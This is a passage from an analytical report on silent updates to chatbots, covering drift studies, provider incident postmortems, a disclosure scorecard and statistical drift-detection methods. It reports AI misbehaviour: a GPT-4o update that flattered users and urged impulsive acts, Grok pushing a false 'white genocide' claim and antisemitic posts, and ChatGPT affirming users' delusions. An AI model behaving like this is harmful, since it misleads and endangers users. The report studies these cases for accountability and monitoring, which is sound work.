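Vasilyev found these five days by searching the data, and anyone who searches enough data will find some odd-looking days by chance. However, the two effort settings moved together closely over the month, with a correlation of 0.93. If five odd days fell at random among the thirty, all five would come before the release of Opus 5.5 about once in 1,100 times. The real odds are less extreme, because a cluster around another date would also have attracted attention. Vasilyev also compared all nine days before the release, including the four ordinary ones, with all the days from the release on, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

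A user of the chat interface would have seen a renamed option and a missing button at Mistral, and nothing for the two Claude models. Vasilyev found no such change in Gemini, but smaller changes could have gone unnoticed in any of the products.

### Does quality follow the clock?

Some users suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times of day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, found that requests were lowest at around 6 to 8 a.m. and highest at around 3 to 4 p.m. Whether providers switch to lighter models when demand is high is unknown, although Anthropic has denied that it lowers quality at those times.

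Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such a rhythm in the answers themselves. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent the same physics question to one snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, ten times every three hours through the API, with the temperature set to 1. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and was about how long two batteries can light two bulbs when connected in different ways. It had four statements, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each one it correctly selected or left out. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 points.

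The scores showed no trend. The fitted line fell by 0.000165 points a day, or about 0.014 over the whole period, and chance could easily have produced a slope of that size (*p* = 0.303).

Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged each group of ten answers and applied a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves and measures the strength of each. Six waves were stronger than the threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff interpreted the pattern as a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week, and calculated that it explained 20.3% of the variance in the averages. They estimated that it moved the score by up to 0.14 points from its lowest value to its highest.

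The paper's own figures do not support the claim that a rhythm explained a fifth of the variance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If only chance varied the answers, averages of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.260 / √10, or 0.082. The observed value was 0.083. Chance therefore accounts for about 98% of the variance in the averages, which leaves about 2% for any rhythm, trend or other change over time. If a rhythm had explained a fifth of the variance, the averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.091. With nearly 700 averages, a difference that large would have been clear.

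The six peaks are also close to what chance would produce. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and, for each frequency, set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. But they tested about 88 frequencies this way, so a series with no rhythm would have produced about four peaks on average (88 × 0.05 = 4.4). If the frequencies were independent, six or more peaks would appear more than a quarter of the time.

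The share of variance in the peaks also doesn't show that they are real. Random noise contains waves of every length, so any six of 88 frequencies would hold about 7% of its variance. The strongest six would hold more because they were selected for their strength.

The periods fit the explanation less well than they seem to. A daily rhythm that changes over the week can produce waves at any whole number of cycles per week, so any peak must lie within half a cycle per week of a predicted frequency. Even so, the peaks at 30.9, 9.6 and 8.6 hours lie almost midway between predicted frequencies. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute such mismatches to the limited resolution of the analysis, which could separate frequencies about a third of a cycle per week apart.

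The researchers also averaged the scores for each combination of weekday and time of day. The average was best on Wednesdays at 9 a.m. German time and worst on Tuesdays at 3 a.m., which they thought might reflect the hours when Americans sleep. Each of the 56 averages is based on about 124 answers, so its standard error is about 0.023. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.11 points between the highest and lowest of 56 such averages, and the paper's colour scale covers a range of about that size.

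GPT-4o could still have had a small rhythm hidden in the remaining variance, and other questions might be more sensitive to it. But if the true average score had varied over time with a standard deviation above about 0.03, the study would probably have detected extra variance. The study is therefore better evidence that a fixed snapshot stayed stable for three months than that its scores rose and fell in a regular cycle. Researchers who monitored the same snapshot by another method in 2025 also detected no change. A new study could test for the rhythm properly by checking fresh data for only the six published periods.

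Tschisgale and Wulff recommend that researchers collect ten answers every hour for at least a week, or at least 1,680 answers per question. Spreading measurements out is a sensible precaution, but their evidence for a weekly rhythm is too weak to justify requiring so many answers in every study.

### Longer series

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, at a cost of about $33,500. They used APIs because chat interfaces limited the number of questions and made it hard to remove the influence of earlier chats. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the design is still useful.

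Some questions, such as how the US chooses a president, had answers that should not depend on the news. Others were about candidates, polls and predictions. Most of the models had no access to the internet, so a lasting change in their answers could not come from new information. Cen and colleagues used a measure of similarity in meaning to track how far each answer was from the average answer to that question over the whole study.

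The researchers found lasting jumps, which they call step changes, on three dates. The one on 2 October affected only GPT-4o and has a clear cause. They were using a model alias, which OpenAI switched at that time from the 13 May snapshot to the 6 August one.

The jump on 3 September is harder to explain, because several Claude and GPT models changed together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, started to preface an answer about the popular vote with an apology that it could not predict the result. Cen and colleagues suggest that companies may adjust their safeguards in response to events. But two competitors are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, and the Claude models included fixed snapshots. On 3 September, the researchers also replaced the Perplexity model they were querying. An accidental change to their own software at the same time would explain the jump more simply,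 although they do not report one. They found no clear cause for the jump on 24 September either.

Another apparent change probably came from how the researchers collected answers. Around 11 October, answers from a version of GPT-4o with web search shifted on every type of question. The researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and incomplete answers became more common at about that time. Anyone monitoring a chatbot has to record changes in the monitoring system as carefully as changes in the product.

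Between the jumps, the answers fluctuated irregularly even at temperature 0, and Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku. Cen and colleagues could not identify the source. A likely candidate is the effect of server load on rounding, which Thinking Machines Lab described the same month Cen and colleagues published. Cen and colleagues also mention gradual drift, but their detailed examples are of jumps and irregular fluctuations.

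Their measure can miss some changes. If a model switched from one kind of answer to another exactly halfway through the study, both kinds would be equally far from the average, and the curve would stay flat. A jump in mid-September would therefore have been hard to see.

Answers from models with web search can also change with the news. Before 15 September, Gemini with search answered that it was too early to say which candidate voters trusted more on the economy, although recent polls favoured Kamala Harris. Over the following days, it sometimes answered that most voters preferred her and sometimes that voters were split. The version without search kept referring to an unnamed "Democratic candidate".

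In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. They based the questions on real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. The shifts were small overall but larger for some topics and models, and they often coincided with new releases. Much of this long-term movement may therefore come from companies replacing one model with another.

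Consistency over periods of this length also depends on the task. Thomas, Romasanta and Priego (2026), in *Jagged competencies*, gave three models the same prompts and data for fifteen weeks to find out whether management researchers could rely on them. The models were ChatGPT, Mistral and a third, which is listed as Llama in one published abstract and Claude in another. Reliability and consistency differed significantly among the three, but under narrow, well-defined conditions the models could give the same results every time. A researcher who needs repeatable results should therefore test the particular task as well as the model.

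Weekly testing can catch brief changes that a before-and-after comparison would miss. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes early results from AI Watchman, a system that asks models about hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 may have begun refusing many more questions about Israel. A month later, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and its refusals returned to normal within a week.

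These episodes resemble the five unusual days of Opus 5, but the evidence for them is weaker. Among hundreds of topics, some will rise suddenly in any given week by chance, as some of the 88 frequencies did in the physics study. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that they cannot establish from their data that company decisions caused the changes.

Studies with only two dates can show a large change but not its timing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The model could have changed overnight or a little each week.

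### Gradual drift or sudden steps

The clearest changes in these studies were sudden. Mistral's answers changed on the day its interface did, GPT-4o's changed when OpenAI moved the alias, and the political shifts often came with new releases. This fits how companies update their products, normally by replacing a model or editing a system prompt all at once.

A curve that rises slowly as the gap between days grows is weak evidence of gradual change, because a single jump can produce one. Mistral changed between days 14 and 15 of Vasilyev's study. One of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans that change, compared with 7 of the 23 pairs a week apart and 14 of the 16 pairs two weeks apart. The longer the gap, the more often the calculation compares the old system with the new one. Mistral's *D* therefore climbed from 0.67 for consecutive days to about 1.0 for pairs 25 days apart, although its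 daily scores fell once and then stayed level.

A temporary episode can have the same effect. Opus 5's five unusual days all came early in the month, so an unusual day is paired with an ordinary one in 21% of comparisons between consecutive days but in 40% of those between days 25 apart. Some of the slow growth in Opus's *D* would therefore have appeared even if the model had not changed outside those five days. The 25-day figures also come from only five pairs of days, so they are sensitive to anything unusual at the start or end of the study.

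Gradual change can still happen, for instance through web search. A company that moves its users to a new model in stages will also produce a smooth trend in the average answer, even though each user's answers change suddenly. Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones because a shift of a few hundredths of a point a week is hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation. So although existing studies show that sudden changes matter more, they cannot rule out small gradual ones.

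How often sudden changes happen is much less certain. Vasilyev found three in one month across four products, counting the two settings of Opus 5 as one product. If such changes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one change per product every six months to about two a month. That month included two new Claude models and a redesign at Mistral, so a quieter period might have produced fewer changes.

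## Changes that providers make without notice, and what they disclose

Vasilyev asked chatbots questions every day for a month and found three shifts in behaviour, but nobody outside the companies knows what caused them. In several other cases, the company later explained that it had changed the model, the servers, the product's settings or the system prompt. Most of these changes reached users without warning.

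### New versions of the model

The best-known early evidence is a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. When they put questions to the same version twice, the answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Run-to-run variation of that size is unlikely to explain the larger changes.

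Critics objected that some of GPT-4's apparent decline came from the format of its answers. For instance, a correct program will fail an automated test that runs the model's code if the model has begun to put formatting marks around it. Such a change would also break a company's software that ran the code directly, but it is poor evidence that the model had become less capable. Both models are now old, and the study is mainly of historical interest.

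A better-documented case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of how this happened.

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour by having it respond to many prompts, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

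OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in advance seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, ChatGPT had served the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. Someone who asked a question on Wednesday 23 April and repeated it a week later would have reached the old model both times and missed the changes in between.

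OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, so at least six versions had appeared under the same name in a year. The company promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to describe their known limitations.

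### Faults on the servers

Errors in how a provider runs a model can change its answers even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic had three such errors at once in August and September 2025, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The longest-lasting fault was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August the company made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and many more requests went to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

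Even the initial error rate of 0.8% could affect many people. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so asking again in the same conversation was a poor way to get a better answer. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

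During those weeks, Sonnet 4's reliability depended on which company's service customers used. Misrouting was far rarer through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

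The hardest fault to find was in the step that picks each token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to narrow the vocabulary to the most likely tokens before choosing one at random. At worst, the method was supposed to drop only very unlikely tokens. But parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Suppose the model gives "hospital" a probability of 80% and "wait" 20%. If the software drops "hospital", the patient will read "wait", even at temperature 0.

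Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, so users would have seen what looked like ordinary run-to-run variation rather than a change in the service. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and warned developers that this fix could itself slightly change which tokens near the cutoff qualify for selection.

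Anthropic took weeks to work out what was wrong. Its tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

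In early September, about four weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic opened an incident about the faults on its status page. In a notice of 9 September, it described two bugs and said that one had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (*Model output quality*, 2025). Eight days later, in its postmortem, it described three bugs and gave the figure of 16%. Anthropic added, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Using a fixed model snapshot through the API did not protect developers from the faults.

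Many users had suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing power. The company replied that it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reprints the statement. Outsiders have no direct way to check whether the company follows this policy. The policy also does not rule out accidental losses of quality from load management, since a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the misrouting from 0.8% to 16%.

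### Product settings

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the models. The changes did not affect the API, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through it would have found nothing wrong.

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Purpose | Effect |
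| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted older reasoning when a user resumed a session after an hour or more | Faster, cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | Added word limits to the system prompt | Shorter answers | A 3% drop on one test |

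*All three changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The word limits also affected Opus 4.7.*

A user of Opus 4.6 who kept the default settings went through six changes in 47 days, counting the repairs, and at least one of the three problems was present on 41 of those days. Users didn't all notice the same problem at the same time, because the deleted reasoning affected only people who had left a session idle. Anthropic received the first complaints in early March but initially found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

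Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make the model faster, accepting slightly worse results. With more effort, the model reasons for longer before it answers, which generally improves the answer but uses more tokens. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company told users about the change in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but enough objected that it reversed the decision after five weeks.

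In the same article, Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true if "model" means the weights, since the company had changed only a setting. But for users who never touched that setting, Anthropic had knowingly made the answers slightly worse to make them faster.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to clear older reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour or more. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn of the session, which left the model without a record of why it had made its edits. The extra processing may also have used up customers' usage limits faster than they expected.

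Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which tests seldom simulate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore could not reproduce it even in versions meant for the public, and took more than a week to find the cause.

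Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing any decline. The limits were 25 words between uses of a tool and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. The company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and one of those tests showed the 3% drop. A loss of that size is easy to miss. If a model normally completes 80% of tasks, a tester would need about 2,900 independent attempts before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%. Comparing results on the same tasks would reduce that number.

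Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to have more staff use the public version. It says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the problems.

### The system prompt

A few lines of hidden instructions can make a chatbot bring up subjects unrelated to the question. This happened in May 2025 to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on X. For a few hours, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one person who received such an answer had asked about a baseball player's statistics.

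xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company has a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one had circumvented it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. This time it also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could review every change, according to IT-Online.

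That promise made the next incident easier to trace. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

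Journalists could date the instruction because Grok's prompt was public, but xAI later blamed a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other software at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions, which affected Grok for 16 hours. If this is right, a reader who checked the published prompt every day would have seen an instruction that looked risky but missed the ones xAI blamed. Publishing a prompt gives outsiders a dated record of that text, but not of everything the software adds to the model's input.

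### When the name stays the same

Developers who use an alias accept that the model behind it will change, but they may not realise how often. Abraham and Bucknall followed deepseek-chat, an alias DeepSeek has offered since May 2024, and found ten documented releases under that name in 19 months, about one every two months. DeepSeek recorded them in its public release notes, so they were not silent updates by the definition used here. But a hospital that had written "deepseek-chat" into its software in 2024 would have had to read those notes regularly to know that it was no longer using the model it had tested.

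A change behind an alias can reverse a safety finding. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages people who are drifting into delusions. It used a language model, Kimi K2, to play a trusting user in 20-turn conversations that opened with topics such as conspiracy theories or signs of mania. Graders counted harmful behaviours in ChatGPT's replies, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as suggesting that the user seek help.

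The team tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those that co-author Samuel Paech had obtained in mid-August for his test SpiralBench. On the same 14 opening prompts, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones about tenfold in August, but helpful ones were ahead by October. GPT-5, the grader used to compare the two months, put the October lead in the same range as the August gap, while the human graders' scores for October give a ratio of only about 2.6 to 1.

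Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but results for another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, were about the same in both months. If the simulated user or the grading had changed between August and October, the scores for both models should have moved. The reversal therefore probably came from a change in the model that OpenAI was serving.

OpenAI describes the alias in its documentation as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so the snapshot behind it was supposed to change. Kirgis and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that behaviour changed although the model, product, interface and version had stayed the same. Their finding does show that a safety result for such an alias needs a date, and that anyone still relying on the August result in October would have been wrong about how the model behaved.

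The two "latest" aliases also behaved differently from the chat interface they were meant to represent. In the October tests, ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API, and its harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Different hidden instructions, safety filters or routing could explain this.

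A change to the model served under a snapshot's name would be more serious. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports what looks like such a change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A DeepSeek model answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged each answer against a standard answer, and the software then raised the probability of using a strategy again if it won and lowered it if it lost.

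Liu tested whether preferences learned on one kind of task would distort what the system learned on another. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. Liu repeated the experiment in June with the same procedure and snapshot name, and all eight runs gave 0.

Liu calls a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation, but the evidence for this inference is weak. The requests went through an intermediary called api2d, which could have switched models or failed to pass on the judgements. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment on the same snapshot through another intermediary, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned, with averages between about 0.9 and 1.3. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot earlier in June, the effect should not have returned. The paper describes this run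 as an official API replication in one place and says in another that nobody attempted one.

The exact zeros are also suspicious because the software picks strategies at random, so two rounds of training should almost never end with identical preferences, even if the judge's verdicts are arbitrary. Exact zeros would appear if the software received no usable verdicts and left all the preferences unchanged. In a separate GPT-4o test in the paper, accuracy and the measure of how strongly preferences concentrate were both exactly zero, and Liu excluded that result as a data error. A similar error may have occurred in June. Tschisgale and Wulff also found no trend in answers collected from this snapshot over three months in 2025.

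Although the rerun does not establish that OpenAI altered a snapshot, it is still a warning to anyone who uses a model through a reseller, because the reseller can also change or break the service.

### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall designed their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, to measure how much an outsider can learn about such changes. It has 29 questions about nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Topics include version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Four further questions apply to seven hosts, companies such as Amazon and Together AI that serve models made by others.

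The nine providers averaged 16.4 of 37 possible points (44%). OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere's 22 points are a slightly higher percentage of its maximum than OpenAI's 23, because two of the questions did not apply to Cohere, which has no comparable public chatbot.

| Practice | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Gives models dated or versioned names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
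| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot name that developers can hold to | 5 of 9 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Includes chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
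| Names the snapshot behind its chat interface | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

*The rows marked "of 7" leave out the two providers without a comparable public chatbot.*

Companies usually announce new models and prices, but they are much less consistent about announcing changes to how an existing model behaves. Mistral is the only provider that includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog, and even Mistral did not name the model behind its September redesign.

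The zero in the last row concerns what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, a term borrowed from the handling of criminal evidence. A company tests a model for safety and publishes the results, and customers then use a model with the same name. To tell whether the results apply to the model customers are using, an outsider needs to know exactly which snapshot the company tested and be able to confirm that the API is serving it. Without both, even a good safety report may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

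OpenAI's detailed safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not state which snapshot produced which scores. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its scores to the model customers use. It states that it ran the tests for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards. Even if a report labelled every score with its snapshot, customers would still have to take the provider's word for which model they are using, because the provider chooses the model name returned with each API answer.

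Companies that host the same model also differ in how they run it and what they disclose. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same weights without publishing its precision. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days. Results from a safety test on one of these services may not apply to another.

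Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version of a model with a hash, a code calculated from the files so that any change to them produces a different code. A tester can record the hash and request the same version later, but must still trust Replicate to run that version. A hash also would not have revealed Anthropic's faults of 2025, when the weights were correct but the servers ran them incorrectly.

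Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by testing models themselves, but six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict this. Only Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI ban the use of their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think the wording could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between direct competitors. Academics routinely publish tests of all these companies' models, so for them the clauses are more of a legal risk than an actual barrier.

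The scorecard's totals are less reliable than its findings that every provider scored zero on certain questions, because the researchers searched specifically for a counterexample to each of those findings. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The text also says that four of nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the figure in brackets beside it is three. An error of one point would move the average by only 0.3 percentage points, but it could change the order of OpenAI and Cohere. The scores also measure only what companies make public, so a company that keeps careful internal records of every change could still score badly.

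### Why providers change first and explain later

Providers have the strongest reason to change a chatbot without notice when it is behaving harmfully. When ChatGPT was encouraging people to act on impulse, OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of recognising the problem, which was faster than restoring the old model. Giving a week's notice would have prolonged the bad advice by a week. Security fixes call for similar speed, since announcing a flaw in a safety filter before fixing it would help attackers find it.

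Cost and convenience are weaker reasons for making changes without notice. Anthropic made all three Claude Code changes to save time or tokens, and none was urgent. It announced the change in reasoning effort inside the product, and users who disliked it could raise the setting again. But users could not counteract the word limits in the system prompt unless they knew about them.

Neither kind of reason justifies silence after a change. OpenAI published its full account a week after completing the April 2025 update. Anthropic explained its server faults about six weeks after the first one, and its Claude Code changes seven weeks after the first. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a company cannot explain a fault it has not found. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a change should trigger disclosure. They expect providers to resist these rules because the rules would raise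 costs, expose companies to more audits and reduce their freedom to make silent updates.

Releasing an update to some users first limits how many people a bad update affects, but it also makes answers less uniform for a time because users are on different versions. OpenAI tests new versions on a small share of users before a general release, and Anthropic has promised more gradual rollouts for risky changes to Claude Code. Mistral's phased redesign also put users on different versions at the same time.

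The public cases are not a fair sample of the changes that providers make. Most came to light because many users noticed something strange and complained, and the company then chose to investigate and publish. Flattery, foreign characters and praise for Hitler are easy to notice. An update that made a chatbot slightly less likely to send people with chest pain to hospital would be harder to notice, because each patient would see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with.

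## How outsiders detect that a model has changed

An outsider can look for a change by asking a chatbot the same questions in two different months and testing whether both sets of answers came from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this comparison for two purposes. It compares answers collected from one endpoint weeks apart to test whether the service has drifted, and it compares an endpoint's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model to test whether a provider is serving the model it advertises.

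### The permutation test

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot the breathless patient's question five times in June and five times in July. All five June answers are "hospital". In July, one is "hospital" and four are "home". The share of "hospital" answers has dropped by 80 percentage points, but chance might have produced the drop even if the chatbot had not changed.

A permutation test calculates how likely that is. If nothing changed, the month attached to each answer is arbitrary, and all 252 ways of dividing the ten answers into two groups of five were equally likely. The groups differ by 80 points or more only if all four "home" answers fall into the same group, which happens in 12 of the 252 divisions. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large without any change, is therefore 12 / 252, or 4.8%.

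Researchers can test whether a model has changed by comparing two sets of its answers, each labelled by the set it came from. If there are too many ways to divide the answers to list them all, a computer shuffles the labels at random, for instance 1,000 times, and counts how often the gap between the sets is at least as large as the real one. The share of shuffles that meet this condition estimates the p-value, and researchers often treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a change. The procedure works for any measure of the difference between two sets, so researchers can use it with scores, texts or probabilities.

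### Repeated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and running one every day would show whether a model's score had changed. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, did so for 40 days but stopped because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

Benchmarks also miss small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models from 2024 with versions of them whose weights were stored at 8-bit precision. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Benchmark scores don't measure changes in wording, length or tone.

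Asking a model to identify itself takes less effort but is even less informative. Cai and colleagues found that models could name their family and developer, but gave their correct size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Adding a system prompt that named Meta as the developer usually led to a wrong answer.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare the texts themselves. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

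average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Outsiders can measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. Suppose the June answers are "go now" and "go today", and the July answers are "wait here" and "wait today". The two answers within each month share one word in the same position, so each month's similarity is 1. Of the four pairs that combine a June answer with a July one, only "go today" and "wait today" have a match, so the average similarity between the months is 0.25. The discrepancy is the sum of the two within-month similarities minus twice the between-month average, or 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. If the model had not changed, the discrepancy would be close to zero on average, because answers from different months would resemble each other as much as answers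 from the same month. A permutation test can then show whether the discrepancy is larger than chance would produce.

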